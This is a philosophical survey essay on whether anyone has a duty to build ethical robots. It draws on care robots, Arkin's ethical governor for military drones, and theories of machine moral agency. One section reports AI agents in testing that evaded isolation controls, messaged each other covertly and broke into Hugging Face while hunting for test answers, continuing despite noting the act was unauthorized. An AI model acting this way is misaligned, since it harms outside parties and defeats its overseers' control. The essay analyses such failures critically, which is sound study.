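- Alejandro Rosas, a philosopher, expects the need to arise only when machines can learn about any subject and move about freely.
- Adam Poulsen, who works on the design of care robots, rejects inevitability as a reason but thinks AMAs will become necessary in healthcare because there are too few carers.

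A forecast that AMAs will be built does not by itself give anyone a duty to build them. If they are inevitable, no duty is needed, and if people can stop them, someone still has to explain why they would be good. Formosa and Ryan grant that inevitability is no reason in favour of an outcome, but suggest that it is a reason not to oppose AMAs. Even this is doubtful, because opposition may delay or improve something that it can't prevent. The 2025 survey *Artificial moral agents* adds that the forecast relies on technological determinism, the idea that technology develops along a path of its own, and that regulation and public resistance can change that path.

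A forecast can show that a condition will hold. If a river is going to flood, the town should build a bank because floods ruin houses, and the forecast only sets the deadline. Likewise, if firms are going to put machines in situations where they will have to make moral decisions, the firms ought to make sure the machines can make them well. This is the conditional duty again, with a reason to start work early. Its moral force comes from the harm that a badly prepared machine would do.

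Poulsen's argument from the shortage of carers could support a stronger conclusion. If an old woman has a claim to care and only a robot can provide it, somebody may owe her the robot. But the shortage depends partly on what societies pay carers, so showing that only a robot could meet her claim takes further argument. The Andersons, who also cite the shortage, say that developing such machines is ethically preferable only as long as people can ensure that the machines behave ethically.

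### Preventing harm

Scheutz holds that morally competent robots are "the only way to minimize human harm". Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that people have always responded to dangerous technology by adding safety features or restricting where others may use it. Lawn mowers have guards, ovens have warning lights, and people keep chainsaws out of nurseries. Machine ethicists, they say, are the first to propose giving the technology moral reasoning instead.

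Formosa and Ryan describe three kinds of case in which safety features may not be enough. A robot may harm nobody but still let harm happen, for example by failing to pull someone out of a river. It may have to choose between people, as a robotic triage nurse does when there isn't enough medicine for everyone. Safety may also conflict with another value, such as a patient's right to refuse her tablets. They add that a machine needs moral capacities in these cases only if handing the decision to a human is impossible, too slow, too inefficient, or for some other reason unnecessary or inappropriate.

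The rescue case is the least convincing. If a pool owner wants a robot to pull out drowning swimmers, its makers can design it to do that, like any other task. The robot needs moral judgment only when it must choose between swimmers because rescuing one means neglecting another.

Choices between people do go beyond ordinary safety engineering. Better brakes make it rarer that a car must hit one of two pedestrians, but they don't determine which one it hits. People can decide that in advance, however. Rosas argues in Poulsen and colleagues that in such dilemmas a car should work out the facts and do what the law requires, with no further moral reasoning of its own. He says much the same of today's care robots. As long as their domain is narrow, programmers can write rules of the form "if the facts are these, do this", and the programmers, rather than the robots, hold the ethical principles.

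The conflict between safety and other values is the strongest of the three. Fossa imagines a patient, weak in body but clear in mind, who decides to stop eating and let herself die. Her robot carer keeps feeding her, gently and without hurting her. The robot is safe, but many people would think its behavior wrong. This is what van Wynsberghe and Robbins asked for, a moral problem that isn't a safety problem. But the problem isn't urgent, because she will refuse food for days and the robot can call a doctor in that time.

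Showing that a machine must have moral judgment of its own requires a case that is both too urgent for it to ask a person and too delicate for a rule. A rule may be good enough for the car in an emergency, and the patient's case, though too delicate for a rule, leaves plenty of time to ask. Some cases probably meet both conditions. Suppose a care robot is alone with a patient at three in the morning when she gets up and heads for the front door. If she is confused, she may die in the cold, but if she is lucid, blocking her way is imprisonment. A nurse is twenty minutes away, and a rule that always bars the door would be wrong if she were leaving because she smelled smoke. Someone watching over a video link might still manage, if the care agency will pay for a person to stay awake. Inefficiency can be a fair reason for leaving humans out, but then the robot is necessary only because of what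 human supervision costs.

Much of what a care robot does won't be like this. Poulsen describes an autonomous wheelchair that lets an impatient user take over the steering, but locks the user out again if a collision is about to happen. He presents it as safe first and ethical second, because users get the independence they want whenever that is safe. But its designers could write that order of priorities into it once, which would make it an example of what Wallach and Allen call operational morality. The example shows that care involves more than safety, but it doesn't show that the wheelchair has to work anything out for itself.

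### Public trust

Some machine ethicists hope that building moral constraints into autonomous machines will make people trust them more. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins ask what people would be trusting. To trust the algorithm, people need to be able to see how it works. A code of conduct would help them trust the designers, and standards and certificates would help them trust the development process, as a Fairtrade label does for coffee. None of these requires a machine to reason about ethics. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also distinguish trust from reliance. People feel betrayed when a friend lets them down, but only disappointed when their car won't start. Finally, they find it inconsistent to argue that robots need moral capacities because nobody can predict what they will do, and then to promise that the public will trust them.

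Rosas denies the inconsistency. He says people should worry about the unpredictability of a machine that understands the world but has no moral guidance, so giving it guidance makes it both less alarming and more trustworthy. Formosa and Ryan are more cautious. They distinguish trust that a thing will behave predictably from trust based on understanding why it acts as it does, and they argue that moral capacities may strengthen one kind of trust while weakening the other. A simple bomb explodes when someone drops it. If a weapon holds back when it detects a child, people can understand why, but its user can be less sure what it will do. A care robot might also deceive a patient with dementia, for her own good, to get her to take her medicine, and that would not make it more trustworthy. They conclude that trust is not a reason for or against AMAs in general.

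There is little evidence on whether AMAs increase trust. Poulsen reports a study with 102 participants in which a care robot that adjusted to individual users' values proved acceptable and usable. But van Wynsberghe and Robbins observe that people accept plenty of things they shouldn't, such as phones that track where they go. Winfield says nobody will know whether AMAs increase trust until someone runs field trials, and he doubts that AMAs will. He would rather an old person could ask her robot "why did you just do that?" and get a plain answer. She might come to trust the robot, whatever its ethics, if it then kept behaving as she expected.

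Even good evidence that moral capacities increase trust would not establish a duty to build them into robots. A manufacturer has a commercial reason to want customers to trust its robot, but it owes them a robot that deserves their trust. Whether the robot needs moral capacities to deserve it depends on what harm could result without them.

### Preventing immoral use

In the film *Robot & Frank*, a retired burglar persuades his care robot to help him commit burglaries again. A robot with some moral sense would presumably have refused. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins object that refusing restricts people's freedom and that it is often unclear what counts as misuse. One of their examples is a car with a breathalyser, which Allen had used to argue for more sensitive machines. A woman who has been drinking at home with her partner tries to escape his violence, but the car won't start. In their other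 example, an elderly person asks a robot for a fourth glass of wine, and it is unclear whether the robot's owner is misusing it or it is simply doing its job.

Formosa and Ryan ask whether a car that cannot consider the woman's danger is better than one that can. They say a relative would usually fetch the wine, because adults may make unhealthy choices. Poulsen and colleagues are less sure and give several answers. Poulsen would have the robot put well-being ahead of pleasure, and he would never turn a breathalyser into an AMA, since it could then make a harmful decision either way. The Andersons would let the robot follow instructions from the patient's doctor, who might want to hear about heavy drinking. Neely thinks it depends on what the robot is for. A machine that merely extends its owner's reach should bring the wine, as a grabbing tool would. One that the owner has accepted as a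 guardian of his health should probably refuse, though perhaps not if he is dying and the wine would cheer him up.

Their disagreement partly supports van Wynsberghe and Robbins's complaint, but human carers would disagree too, and somebody still has to decide about the wine. The car case is easier to resolve, because Allen's recorded override would let the woman escape and leave her answerable for the decision, without the car having to understand anything about domestic violence.

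Neely calls the prevention of misuse "a pretty bad reason" for building AMAs. Almost any object can serve a bad purpose, she says, and nobody insists that all objects be light just because someone might drop a heavy one on a passer-by. The comparison works for grabbers and knives, but less well for a machine that supplies skill as well as force. A burglar with a crowbar has to plan the break-in himself, whereas a capable robot might find the window, pick the lock and plan the escape for him. Its sellers therefore have a stronger reason to make it refuse some requests, much as a locksmith ought to be careful about whom he teaches. But Winfield and a colleague showed that altering less than one line of code could turn an ethical robot into a competitive or aggressive one, so the part that prevents misuse can itself become the target.

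### Alternatives to autonomy

Wallach and Allen make independence from human oversight part of their definition of an AMA. The reviewer of *Moral Machines* who pointed out that lifts have no trolley problem also thought that this definition draws attention away from other ways of making powerful machines safe, of which there are at least three.

One is separation from people, which is how factory and mining robots mostly work and why the lift runs in a shaft. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins make a similar point about the Go program AlphaGo. Its designers can't predict its next move, but this is harmless because it can only place stones on a board. Robbins later developed this into a proposal he calls envelopment. A dishwasher, for example, washes dishes inside a box, so it can't hit someone while reaching for a plate, as a humanoid robot might. For self-driving cars, the box would be a zone with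 special signs and markings, closed to pedestrians, cyclists and human drivers.

Formosa and Ryan object that such zones would leave everyone outside them exposed to human drivers, who may be more dangerous, and that inside a zone a car could still break down in front of another or an animal could get in. These are fair points about cars, and if self-driving cars are safer, keeping them separate would lead to more deaths. But the objections don't apply to every machine. A hospital can keep its delivery robot in the service corridor, for example, without anyone dying as a result.

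Another alternative is human intervention, which for the reviewer included continuous human control as well as robots that stop and wait for help. With a surgical robot, the surgeon controls every movement while the machine improves her sight and precision. The reviewer thought this close control made such robots possible in a field with ethical standards as strict as medicine's. But intervention needs people, and automation tends to remove them. When Los Angeles introduced rubbish trucks with robotic arms, it gave the driver a powerful tool and removed the second crew member, who might have monitored its use.

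The third alternative is licensing and ownership. Technology can tie a machine securely to a responsible person, as a licence and a number plate tie a car to its driver and owner. This gives that person a reason to prevent the machine's next bad decision, although it doesn't stop a bad decision as it happens.

The reviewer thought military robots were the hardest case for these alternatives. The philosopher Robert Sparrow had argued that if small groups of soldiers commanded large numbers of robots, as military planners intended, nobody could oversee them all. He concluded that the robots would have to be AMAs. But he doubted that anyone could build adequate AMAs in time, so he called for a ban on such robots.

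The reviewer also accused the book of making some cases seem more urgent than they are. Wallach and Allen use "(ro)bots" to cover both physical robots and software, including programs that collect personal data from the web. Their argument that humans cannot step in is based on systems like the power grid, where events move too fast. A company that mines data is under no comparable time pressure. It could have a person check what its software does, and if it doesn't, the reason is probably cost.

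This seems right about data mining, and it suggests asking who set the deadline and who would suffer if the machine missed it. In an emergency stop, physics sets the deadline, and a pedestrian would suffer. Byford, in Poulsen and colleagues, groups stock-market algorithms with self-driving cars as systems too fast for human judgment. But traders chose that speed to beat other traders, and if they all had to slow down, it isn't obvious that anyone else would be worse off. If a firm chooses to work faster than people can supervise, it can't use the lack of supervision to show that moral machines are necessary.

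The test doesn't give the same result for all software, however. A program that controls a hospital's ventilators faces real deadlines, just as a car does. The reviewer also expected software to be easier to restrain than robots, because a computer can log every access to a record, but events in 2026 cast some doubt on that.

### Agents that left their test environment

In July 2026, without being told to, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents had found unauthorised ways to communicate with one another, and a main cause of the break-in was their search for the answers to their test. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent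 root cause investigations* mentions similar incidents at Anthropic and dozens more across the major AI companies, documented by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

OpenAI was reporting on itself, and the independent check on its account was limited. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked for an analysis only of events between 7 and 13 July.

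The incident supports the premise that designers can't foresee everything their machines will do. It is less clear that the agents lacked moral information. OpenAI published reasoning from the agents, which is text a model produces before it acts. In it, one agent noted that attacking an outside company was "arguably unauthorized" and then returned to its goal. Another paused over a similar step, and a fellow agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, though nothing in the outside world required them to hurry. Such text may not reveal what drives a model, but if it is any guide, the agents could recognize the relevant consideration, and it did not stop the attack. A machine that can describe a moral problem doesn't yet have functional morality in Wallach and Allen's sense, because the problem also has to affect what it does.

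The incident also raises a problem for van Wynsberghe and Robbins's definition. Under it, an agent that declined to break into a stranger's computer might be making only a "security decision", though most people would say it was respecting someone else's property. OpenAI responded with stricter isolation and monitoring, and also with more alignment training, which tries to make a model's goals match what its developers intend.

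Separation failed here in a way that it doesn't with a lift or a dishwasher, because these agents searched for gaps in the enclosure and shared what they found. A barrier gives less protection against machines that can do this, and what they tend to do when they find a gap matters more. This is probably the best new evidence that external safeguards may not be enough.

The evidence about human oversight is weaker, because OpenAI oversaw its agents badly. An internal team noticed the unauthorised messages and some forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not understand how important these were, and the tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. Six weeks is long enough for a person to step in. Events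 moved faster once the break-in began, and OpenAI now wants safeguards that work as fast as the agents do. But OpenAI chose to run so many agents with reduced safeguards, and it could have run fewer or waited.

All of this happened in OpenAI's own tests. The model chiefly responsible was for internal research, and OpenAI never intended to release it. Agents running on another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also copied some of Hugging Face's private data. A duty that begins "if you deploy autonomous machines" would therefore have come too late to protect Hugging Face. The condition should be something like "if you run a machine where it can affect other people", which covers tests as well as sales.

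Afterwards OpenAI quarantined the model and delayed its most advanced training runs. It also said it would slow the growth of its systems' capabilities when its safeguards needed time to catch up. A company that can do this after an accident could have done it before one, so a single developer can hold back even in a competitive industry. OpenAI also warned that many other models, including open-source ones, would soon be able to do similar things. If so, protecting people from other developers' agents would take an agreement or a law, because one company's pause only protects them from its own agents.

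## Whether machines could act better than people

The arguments so far are about how to make machines that are already on their way less dangerous. Another kind of argument starts from human failings. People harm one another when they are frightened, angry or biased, often breaking rules they accept. If a machine could reliably do better, the people it would spare have an interest in someone building it, whether or not anyone had planned to. Unlike the spread of autonomous robots, this kind of argument could support the unconditional duty O(E).

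### Arkin's case for military robots

The best-known argument that machines could act better than people concerns war. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argued in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) that robots could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, and so kill fewer civilians. He did not expect them to be perfectly ethical.

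Arkin gave six reasons why robots could act better than soldiers. A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it isn't sure who is in front of it. It may have better sensors than a soldier, and it can combine information from many sources faster. It need not feel anger or fear. It need not be prone to "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress fit new information to what they already expect. He cites the belief that this contributed to the American cruiser Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Finally, a robot serving alongside soldiers could watch everyone's conduct and report abuses.

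Some of these advantages don't require a robot that decides to kill. Soldiers can use better sensors too, and an unarmed robot with a camera could report abuses. A pilot who flies a drone from another continent has no need to shoot first in self-defence. Arkin replies that abuses happen with remotely flown drones as well, and that distance can make killing easier by hiding its results. His case therefore rests mainly on the human mind, and his evidence about that comes largely from a survey of American troops in Iraq, which the US Army carried out in 2006:

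- About 10% of soldiers and marines reported mistreating noncombatants.
- Fewer than half of the soldiers (47%) and of the marines (38%) thought that troops owed noncombatants dignity and respect.
- 17% agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents.
- Well over a third would allow torture to save a comrade or to get important information.
- 45% of soldiers and 60% of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent noncombatant.

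Troops with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to mistreat people as those with low levels, and troops who had lost a member of their team also committed more violations.

The first figure is less dramatic than it sounds. *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* (Wood, 2007) reported that "mistreating" covered theft and needless damage to property as well as hitting and kicking. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) gives slightly higher figures for the 1,320 soldiers in the same survey: 13% had damaged property without need and 6% had hit or kicked someone. None of these figures includes unlawful killings, which Arkin most wants to prevent. Still, a tenth of those surveyed said they had mistreated someone, which is hard to reconcile with the Army's acting surgeon general telling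 reporters that troops with hostile thoughts had not acted on them.

Arkin concludes that it is unrealistic to expect normal human beings, even with training, to keep to the laws of war amid the horror of battle. Warner and his colleagues tested training that officers in one American division in Iraq gave their troops between December 2007 and January 2008. It consisted of 60 to 90 minutes of discussion, built around clips from films such as *Platoon*. In anonymous surveys of randomly chosen soldiers from one brigade, 54 of 397 (13.6%) reported needless damage to property before the training, and 21 of 421 (5.0%) did about three months after it. The share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a noncombatant rose from 36.0% to 58.9%. The study had no untrained comparison group, and even after three months, soldiers whose own officers had led the discussions may have been less willing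 to admit to misconduct. Still, the results suggest that robots should be compared with well-trained soldiers. If an hour and a half of discussion would prevent many abuses, a state can't claim that it must build ethical robots to prevent them.

### The ethical governor

Arkin's laboratory designed a component called the ethical governor, named after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. It sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that would carry it out, and it works in four steps:

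1. It turns sensor readings and mission data into statements such as "the target is inside the permitted zone" or "the target is near a hospital". Someone counts as an enemy only if the robot's certainty exceeds a threshold that people set before the mission.
2. It checks the prohibitions, which come from the laws of war and from the mission's rules of engagement. One violation is enough to stop the attack.
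3. It checks whether any rule of engagement requires an attack. If none does, the robot holds its fire.
4. It searches the available weapons and release points for the combination that is likely to destroy the target with the least harm to civilians and buildings. More important targets justify more harm, up to a limit.

Suppose P₁ to Pₙ are the prohibitions as they apply to the proposed attack, R₁ to Rₘ are the rules that would require it, d is the expected collateral damage and L(s) is the most damage allowed for a target of military importance s. The robot may then fire only if

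¬P₁ ∧ … ∧ ¬Pₙ, and R₁ ∨ … ∨ Rₘ, and d ≤ L(s).

If the governor blocks an attack, it tells the planning software and the operator which rule was at stake.

The laboratory demonstrated this in two simulated scenarios. In the first, a drone finds enemy soldiers at a funeral, inside a zone where it may attack, but the governor stops the attack because the cemetery counts as cultural property. In the second, an enemy convoy has stopped between a hospital, a crowded block of flats and a taxi. The governor finds a place to drop a 500-pound bomb that spares both buildings, though the people in the taxi may die.

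Whether bystanders may be put at risk depends on L(s), a table with five levels of military importance and four levels of damage. The designers filled it in with hypothetical values for the demonstration. In a real robot, an officer or lawyer would have to decide how many bystanders may be put at risk for a convoy, and the governor would apply the answer. Most of the governor's morality is operational in Wallach and Allen's sense, because people have made the difficult judgments in advance. That may be enough for Arkin's purposes, since a soldier who kicks a prisoner usually knows it is against the rules, and Arkin wants a machine that follows them.

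But the governor can only follow the rule if the robot can tell fighters from civilians. The project assumed that robots would eventually do this accurately, and Arkin lists it among the "daunting problems" that remain. An angry soldier may hurt someone he knows to be a civilian, but a robot that feels no anger may still kill someone it has wrongly classified as a fighter. A survey of soldiers' attitudes and a simulation in which identification is reliable can't show which would happen more often.

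Arkin also restricts the robots to what he calls bounded morality, meaning moral standards for the particular missions a system is designed to carry out. In a printed debate on such weapons, his examples were clearing rooms, countering snipers and guarding the perimeter of a demilitarised zone in high-intensity war between states. He says elsewhere that robots of this kind are not a short-term goal for counterinsurgency. Yet the misconduct figures he relies on come from a survey of troops fighting an insurgency, where soldiers live among civilians and often can't tell who the enemy is.

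### A moral imperative to use them?

Arkin comes closest to claiming a duty in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*. If a robot could follow the laws of war better than humans do, he writes, there "may even exist a moral imperative for its use". He compares this to Human Rights Watch's position on precision-guided weapons in cities. He thinks the organisation contradicted itself in 2012 by calling for a ban on lethal autonomous robots before anyone had found out whether they would protect civilians better.

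In a piece carried by The World (2013), he said he assumed in his research that war is inevitable and that armies will eventually use autonomous systems in it. His imperative holds without the second assumption. If a robot would spare civilians whom soldiers would have killed, an army has a reason to use it even if no army has one yet. The imperative is therefore stronger than the conditional duty, which an army could meet by having no robots. It is also a duty to particular people, the civilians in the war zone, who already have a claim not to be killed unlawfully.

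It does depend on success, which requires more than good conduct in each battle. The total number of civilians unlawfully killed is the number of wars multiplied by the average number killed in each. Robots that cut that average by 40% would still increase the total if they made wars more than two-thirds more frequent, for instance because governments risked fewer of their own soldiers. Arkin mentions this worry, along with proliferation and hacking, and says that he has answered it elsewhere. But any answer would have to rest on a prediction about how governments will behave, which a robotics laboratory has no special means of making.

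He calls the governor "baby-steps" and says it is too early to tell whether the venture will succeed. He told the science writer Paul Hyman that he did not know whether the US Defense Department meant to use his architecture. He also supports a moratorium until such weapons meet international standards, and says he is not averse to a ban. He could hardly accept either if he thought the imperative already applied. So far, his argument gives states a reason to do the research, and they would have a duty to use the robots only if the research went well.

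### Who would answer for a robot's war crime

Some critics think using such robots would be wrong even if they worked. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) asked who should be held responsible if an autonomous weapon did something that would normally be a war crime. He argued that it can't be the designers, because they built the weapon to make its own choices, or the commanding officer, who sent it out but did not control what it decided. It can't be the machine, because it is too unlike us for blame or punishment to mean anything. Sparrow concluded that nobody would be responsible. He holds that a war can be just only if somebody can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it, so he thinks using such weapons would be unethical.

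Several philosophers have tried to identify who could be held responsible for what autonomous weapons do. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, divides responsibility among the military chain of command. A senior officer might also agree beforehand to answer for whatever the robots do, as a minister may resign over a department's mistake. Arkin treats the robot like any other weapon and would blame the scientists, manufacturers, politicians, commanders or soldiers who misuse it. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects Sparrow's argument entirely and denies that autonomous weapons are wrong in principle.

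These replies work well for negligence. An officer who sends a robot built for open desert into a crowded market has done something wrong, whatever the robot then does. The replies work less well when everyone has been careful and the robot still shoots a child. The army can dismiss an officer who has agreed to take the blame, but the child's parents may feel that it has punished someone who wasn't at fault.

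Whether this defeats Arkin's argument depends on how much it matters that someone can be held responsible. If soldiers taking a village would unlawfully kill three people and robots would kill one, Sparrow's condition would still favour the soldiers, because they might be tried, while there may be nobody to try for a killing by a robot. The villagers, who don't know which of them would die, would presumably choose the robots, and it seems odd to send soldiers instead just so that somebody can be punished for the villagers' deaths. The condition is easier to defend on practical grounds, since armies that can't punish anyone may stop taking care. But that defence relies on expecting more deaths in the long run, which is the kind of comparison Arkin proposes.

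In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow (2016) later objected that the relation between a fighter and the enemy he aims at must express some respect, even when it ends in killing, and that a robot conveys either no respect or disrespect. He admits that the theoretical case for calling such weapons evil in themselves is weaker than critics have sometimes claimed, but still thinks it strong enough to support a prohibition. A response in the same journal, also called *Robots and Respect* (2016), holds that autonomous weapons do not really differ from accepted ones in this regard. It adds that sending robots is consistent with respect where soldiers would be permissible but robots would kill fewer civilians. The second point seems hard to reject, at least from the civilians' side. Sharkey (2018) takes a similar view of the related objection from human dignity, arguing that other weapons also offend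 against dignity, so opponents of autonomous weapons should not rely on that objection alone.

Emotion can also restrain soldiers. The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* points out that people who feel mercy can choose not to kill even when killing is permissible. Arkin himself cites some evidence of restraint from interviews with 400 American soldiers of the Second World War. Only 15% had fired at the enemy in an engagement, though 80% had the chance. Historians have since disputed the figure. Arkin takes it to show how hard it is to make people fight, but it could equally show that human armies spare many enemies whom robots would kill. The governor holds fire when no rule requires an attack, but when a rule does require one, it can't decide to let a beaten and exhausted man go. The laws of war would permit killing him, so a robot could obey them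 better than any human army has and still kill more people.

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty whose members decide by consensus. In 2023 they asked a group of experts to work out the elements of a possible agreement and report to the treaty's review conference, planned for November 2026. As of early October 2026, no treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons.

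### Dietrich's successors

Arkin wants robots to help people behave less badly in wars that people go on fighting. The philosopher Eric Dietrich went much further in a 2001 article subtitled "Why we should build the better robots of our nature". As van Wynsberghe and Robbins quote him, he holds that humans are genetically hardwired to be immoral, and he proposes that we "exit the stage" and leave the planet to machines that would be a vast improvement on us, if not perfect angels. His argument seems to need four premises:

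1. Evolution has given human beings dispositions that make them harm one another, and they can't get rid of them.
2. People could build machines that lack these dispositions and have the better ones.
3. A world of such machines would be morally better than a world of people.
4. If we can replace our world with a morally better one, we ought to, even if there is no place in it for us.

The first premise is half true. In a paper by Poulsen and colleagues, Alejandro Rosas points out that natural selection gave people special mechanisms for cooperation as well as a selfish drive, so they are both selfish and moral. He still sees much merit in the view that machines could be morally superior, because they could have the impartial side of human nature without the selfish side. Susan and Michael Anderson agree with Dietrich that evolution has biased people towards themselves and their own group,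 and that designers could leave this bias out of machines.

Both stop before the fourth premise, where most readers stop agreeing. We ordinarily think that people who behave badly should behave better, and that others may restrain them if they don't, but not that they should make way for someone nicer. A teacher with an unruly class may wish for better pupils, but her duty is to teach the ones she has. The premise implies that people matter only for their good conduct and should be replaced when something that behaves better is available. It also fits poorly with the machines' supposed virtue, since a being much kinder than we are would presumably not want us to disappear for its sake.

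The third premise is also less secure than it looks. An empty planet would contain no cruelty, but few people would call that an improvement. A world of machines could be better than ours only if its existence mattered to somebody, which probably means that the machines must be conscious and have lives worth living. Dietrich's duty would also be odd because nobody could claim to be owed it. The machines don't exist yet, and existing people would be asked to give way to them.

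The Andersons defend a position they place between Dietrich's and Aristotle's. They say that robots that behave more ethically than most people could serve as role models, and that we might improve by dealing with them. This keeps Dietrich's first two premises but drops his conclusion that humans should exit. However, people don't always imitate those who behave well, particularly those who seem to find it easy. A robot that has never been tempted to lose its temper may not have much to teach someone who often loses theirs.

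### Better judges, or only better behaved

The computer scientist James Gips wrote in 1994 that few people live as flawless moral saints, but that "a robot could". Van Wynsberghe and Robbins read this as a claim that machines would be better at moral reasoning, and object that somebody would first need a standard of moral truth to measure them by. Philosophers disagree about whether there are moral truths and how anyone could know them. If a machine's output included a moral truth that nobody had noticed before, we would have to take it on faith. A machine that makes the same choice every time is an improvement only if the choice is right. And if moral judgment requires emotions, as some philosophers think, a machine without them lacks something it needs.

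Rosas answers that this brings in scepticism where it doesn't belong. Few of us would dismiss the declaration of human rights as a fiction, so we already know a minimum that machines should share with us. Neely adds that people have to act before ethicists have settled their disagreements, and machines would have to do their best as well. She doubts that they would reason better than people, except perhaps in keeping all the relevant factors in view. Alan Winfield is more doubtful, because his experiments with a robot facing a balanced dilemma persuaded him that it is a fallacy to think a robot can resolve dilemmas better than humans can.

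The two sides are partly talking about different abilities, namely working out what is right in difficult cases and doing what is right in easy ones. Most of the conduct in the Iraq survey involved easy cases. Nobody needs a theory of moral truth to know that soldiers shouldn't steal from civilians, and Rosas says that human failings come mostly from temptation and seldom from ignorance of the rules. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins's objections count heavily against machines that judge difficult cases, but hardly at all against machines that reliably follow rules everyone accepts. The objection about emotion applies to both, however, since guilt and sympathy help people follow rules as well as interpret them. Arkin's laboratory worked on giving a robot something like guilt, so that it would become more restrained after a violation, which suggests that he didn't think calm was enough.

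Language models now offer moral advice to anyone who asks. If people rated this advice against that of human advisers, high ratings would show that they liked it, but not necessarily that the models were good moral judges. Raters can tell whether an answer is clear and considerate, and they probably think better of it if it agrees with them, but they don't see what happens to the person who follows it. If people are poor moral judges, which is a premise of the argument for better machines, their approval is weak evidence that a machine judges well. Their approval would be stronger evidence if they were good judges, but then machines would have less to improve on. Good advice also wouldn't show that a system acts well. For example, one of the agents in the Hugging Face break-in noted the objection to the attack but carried on.

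Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also worry that people who hand their moral decisions to machines will lose the ability to make them. They cite Aristotle's view that learning to live morally through practice is part of a good life. Adam Poulsen compares this to Socrates' fear that writing would weaken people's memories, which he says nobody has shown to be true. Neely remarks that owning a calculator doesn't stop her from doing some arithmetic herself. But many adults who own one can no longer do long division, so it is not an ideal example. How much harm lost practice does depends on who would otherwise suffer. A guard's missed chance to practise self-control matters little if a machine keeps a prisoner from being beaten, but a man who lets a machine tell him whether to forgive his brother may lose something by asking.

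The claim that machines would be better judges than people doesn't support a duty to build them, at least while nobody can check it. The more modest claim that machines would follow agreed rules more reliably can support such a duty where the rules protect people and people often break them. Their moral capacity would still have to be the reason they were more reliable, because something without that capacity, such as a locked evidence cupboard, can't be bribed either.

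### Learning about morality by building it

Gips also hoped that building ethical machines would teach us to behave more ethically. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that it would tell us little about human morality, because people don't reason by ethical theories. Psychology experiments suggest that emotion, our evolutionary past and irrelevant features of a situation all influence moral judgment, and none of these would influence a program built on Kant or Bentham.

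That is a good reply to anyone who hopes to learn how people think. Winfield says, though, that even simple robots let him test a theory of how agents predict the consequences of their actions, in ways that would be hard with human subjects. The reply is weaker against someone who wants to improve ethics itself. The Andersons expect that working from cases on which ethicists agree will reveal inconsistencies and principles that nobody has stated before. They also think it is useful to ask how machines should treat us, because none of us can plan on being the machine. They compare this to John Rawls's thought experiment, in which people choose principles of justice without knowing their place in society.

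Arkin's table of acceptable damage illustrates what people can learn from building a robot. Commanders have always weighed bystanders' lives against military gains, often without putting a number on either. A programmer has to fill in every cell, so somebody must say how much harm a target of moderate importance justifies, and others can then object. But people could fill in the table and argue over it without building the robot.

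For that reason, the hope of understanding morality better supports research but gives nobody a duty to put a robot into service. It may matter more when combined with Arkin's argument. A state that goes to war can't know whether it ought to use such robots until someone has found out how well they distinguish civilians from fighters and how they compare with properly trained soldiers. If the state owes civilians reasonable care, it may owe them some effort to find out. It could do that with sensors, simulations and unarmed trials, which might show that civilians would be safer with the soldiers.

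## Whether a machine can be a moral agent, and whether the duty depends on it

Research into ethical robots would be wasted if such robots were impossible in principle. Allen and Wallach replied to the charge that "moral machine" is a contradiction in terms, but philosophers who study agency have made a more careful version of it. As an argument against the duty, it runs like this:

1. An ethical robot would have to be a moral agent.
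2. Moral agency takes more than suitable behaviour. It takes something like consciousness, free will or the capacity to act for reasons.
3. No machine can have what it takes.
4. So nobody can build an ethical robot.
5. Nobody has a duty to do the impossible.
6. So nobody has a duty to build ethical robots.

The argument depends largely on what "can" means in the third step. If machines merely lack these capacities today, nobody can build an ethical robot yet, but there could still be a duty to try.

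Most of the dispute has been about what moral agency requires. In *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*, Behdadi and Munthe (2020) divide the participants into two camps. Those who hold the standard view require rationality, free will or autonomy, and phenomenal consciousness, meaning there is something it is like to be the agent. Functionalists require only certain behaviour and reactions, which the other camp regards as mere signs of those capacities.

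### Agency without a mind

The best-known functionalists are Floridi and Sanders (2004), who in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* defend what they call "mind-less morality". They set three conditions for being an agent. It must be interactive, so that it responds to a stimulus by changing its state. It must be autonomous, which here means that it can also change its state without a stimulus. And it must be adaptable, so that it can change the rules by which it gets from one state to the next. If s is the agent's state, i its input and f the rule it is following at time t, then

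s(t+1) = f_t(s(t), i(t)).

An interactive agent's state depends on its input, an autonomous agent's state can change without input, and an adaptable agent's rule for changing state itself changes over time.

Whether something meets these conditions depends on the level of abstraction, meaning the set of features an observer chooses to describe. Suppose a chess program adjusts its strategy after every game. Its rules look fixed to someone who watches a single game but not to someone who follows it for a season. The engineer who wrote the learning procedure may see fixed rules again, because the procedure stays the same.

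Floridi and Sanders define a moral agent as one whose actions can do good or evil, and they treat morality as a threshold. An agent is good if none of its actions does more harm than people will accept, and evil if even one does. This standard is so strict that few people would meet it. Whoever sets the threshold must also make the hard moral judgement, much like whoever filled in the table of acceptable damage for Arkin's governor.

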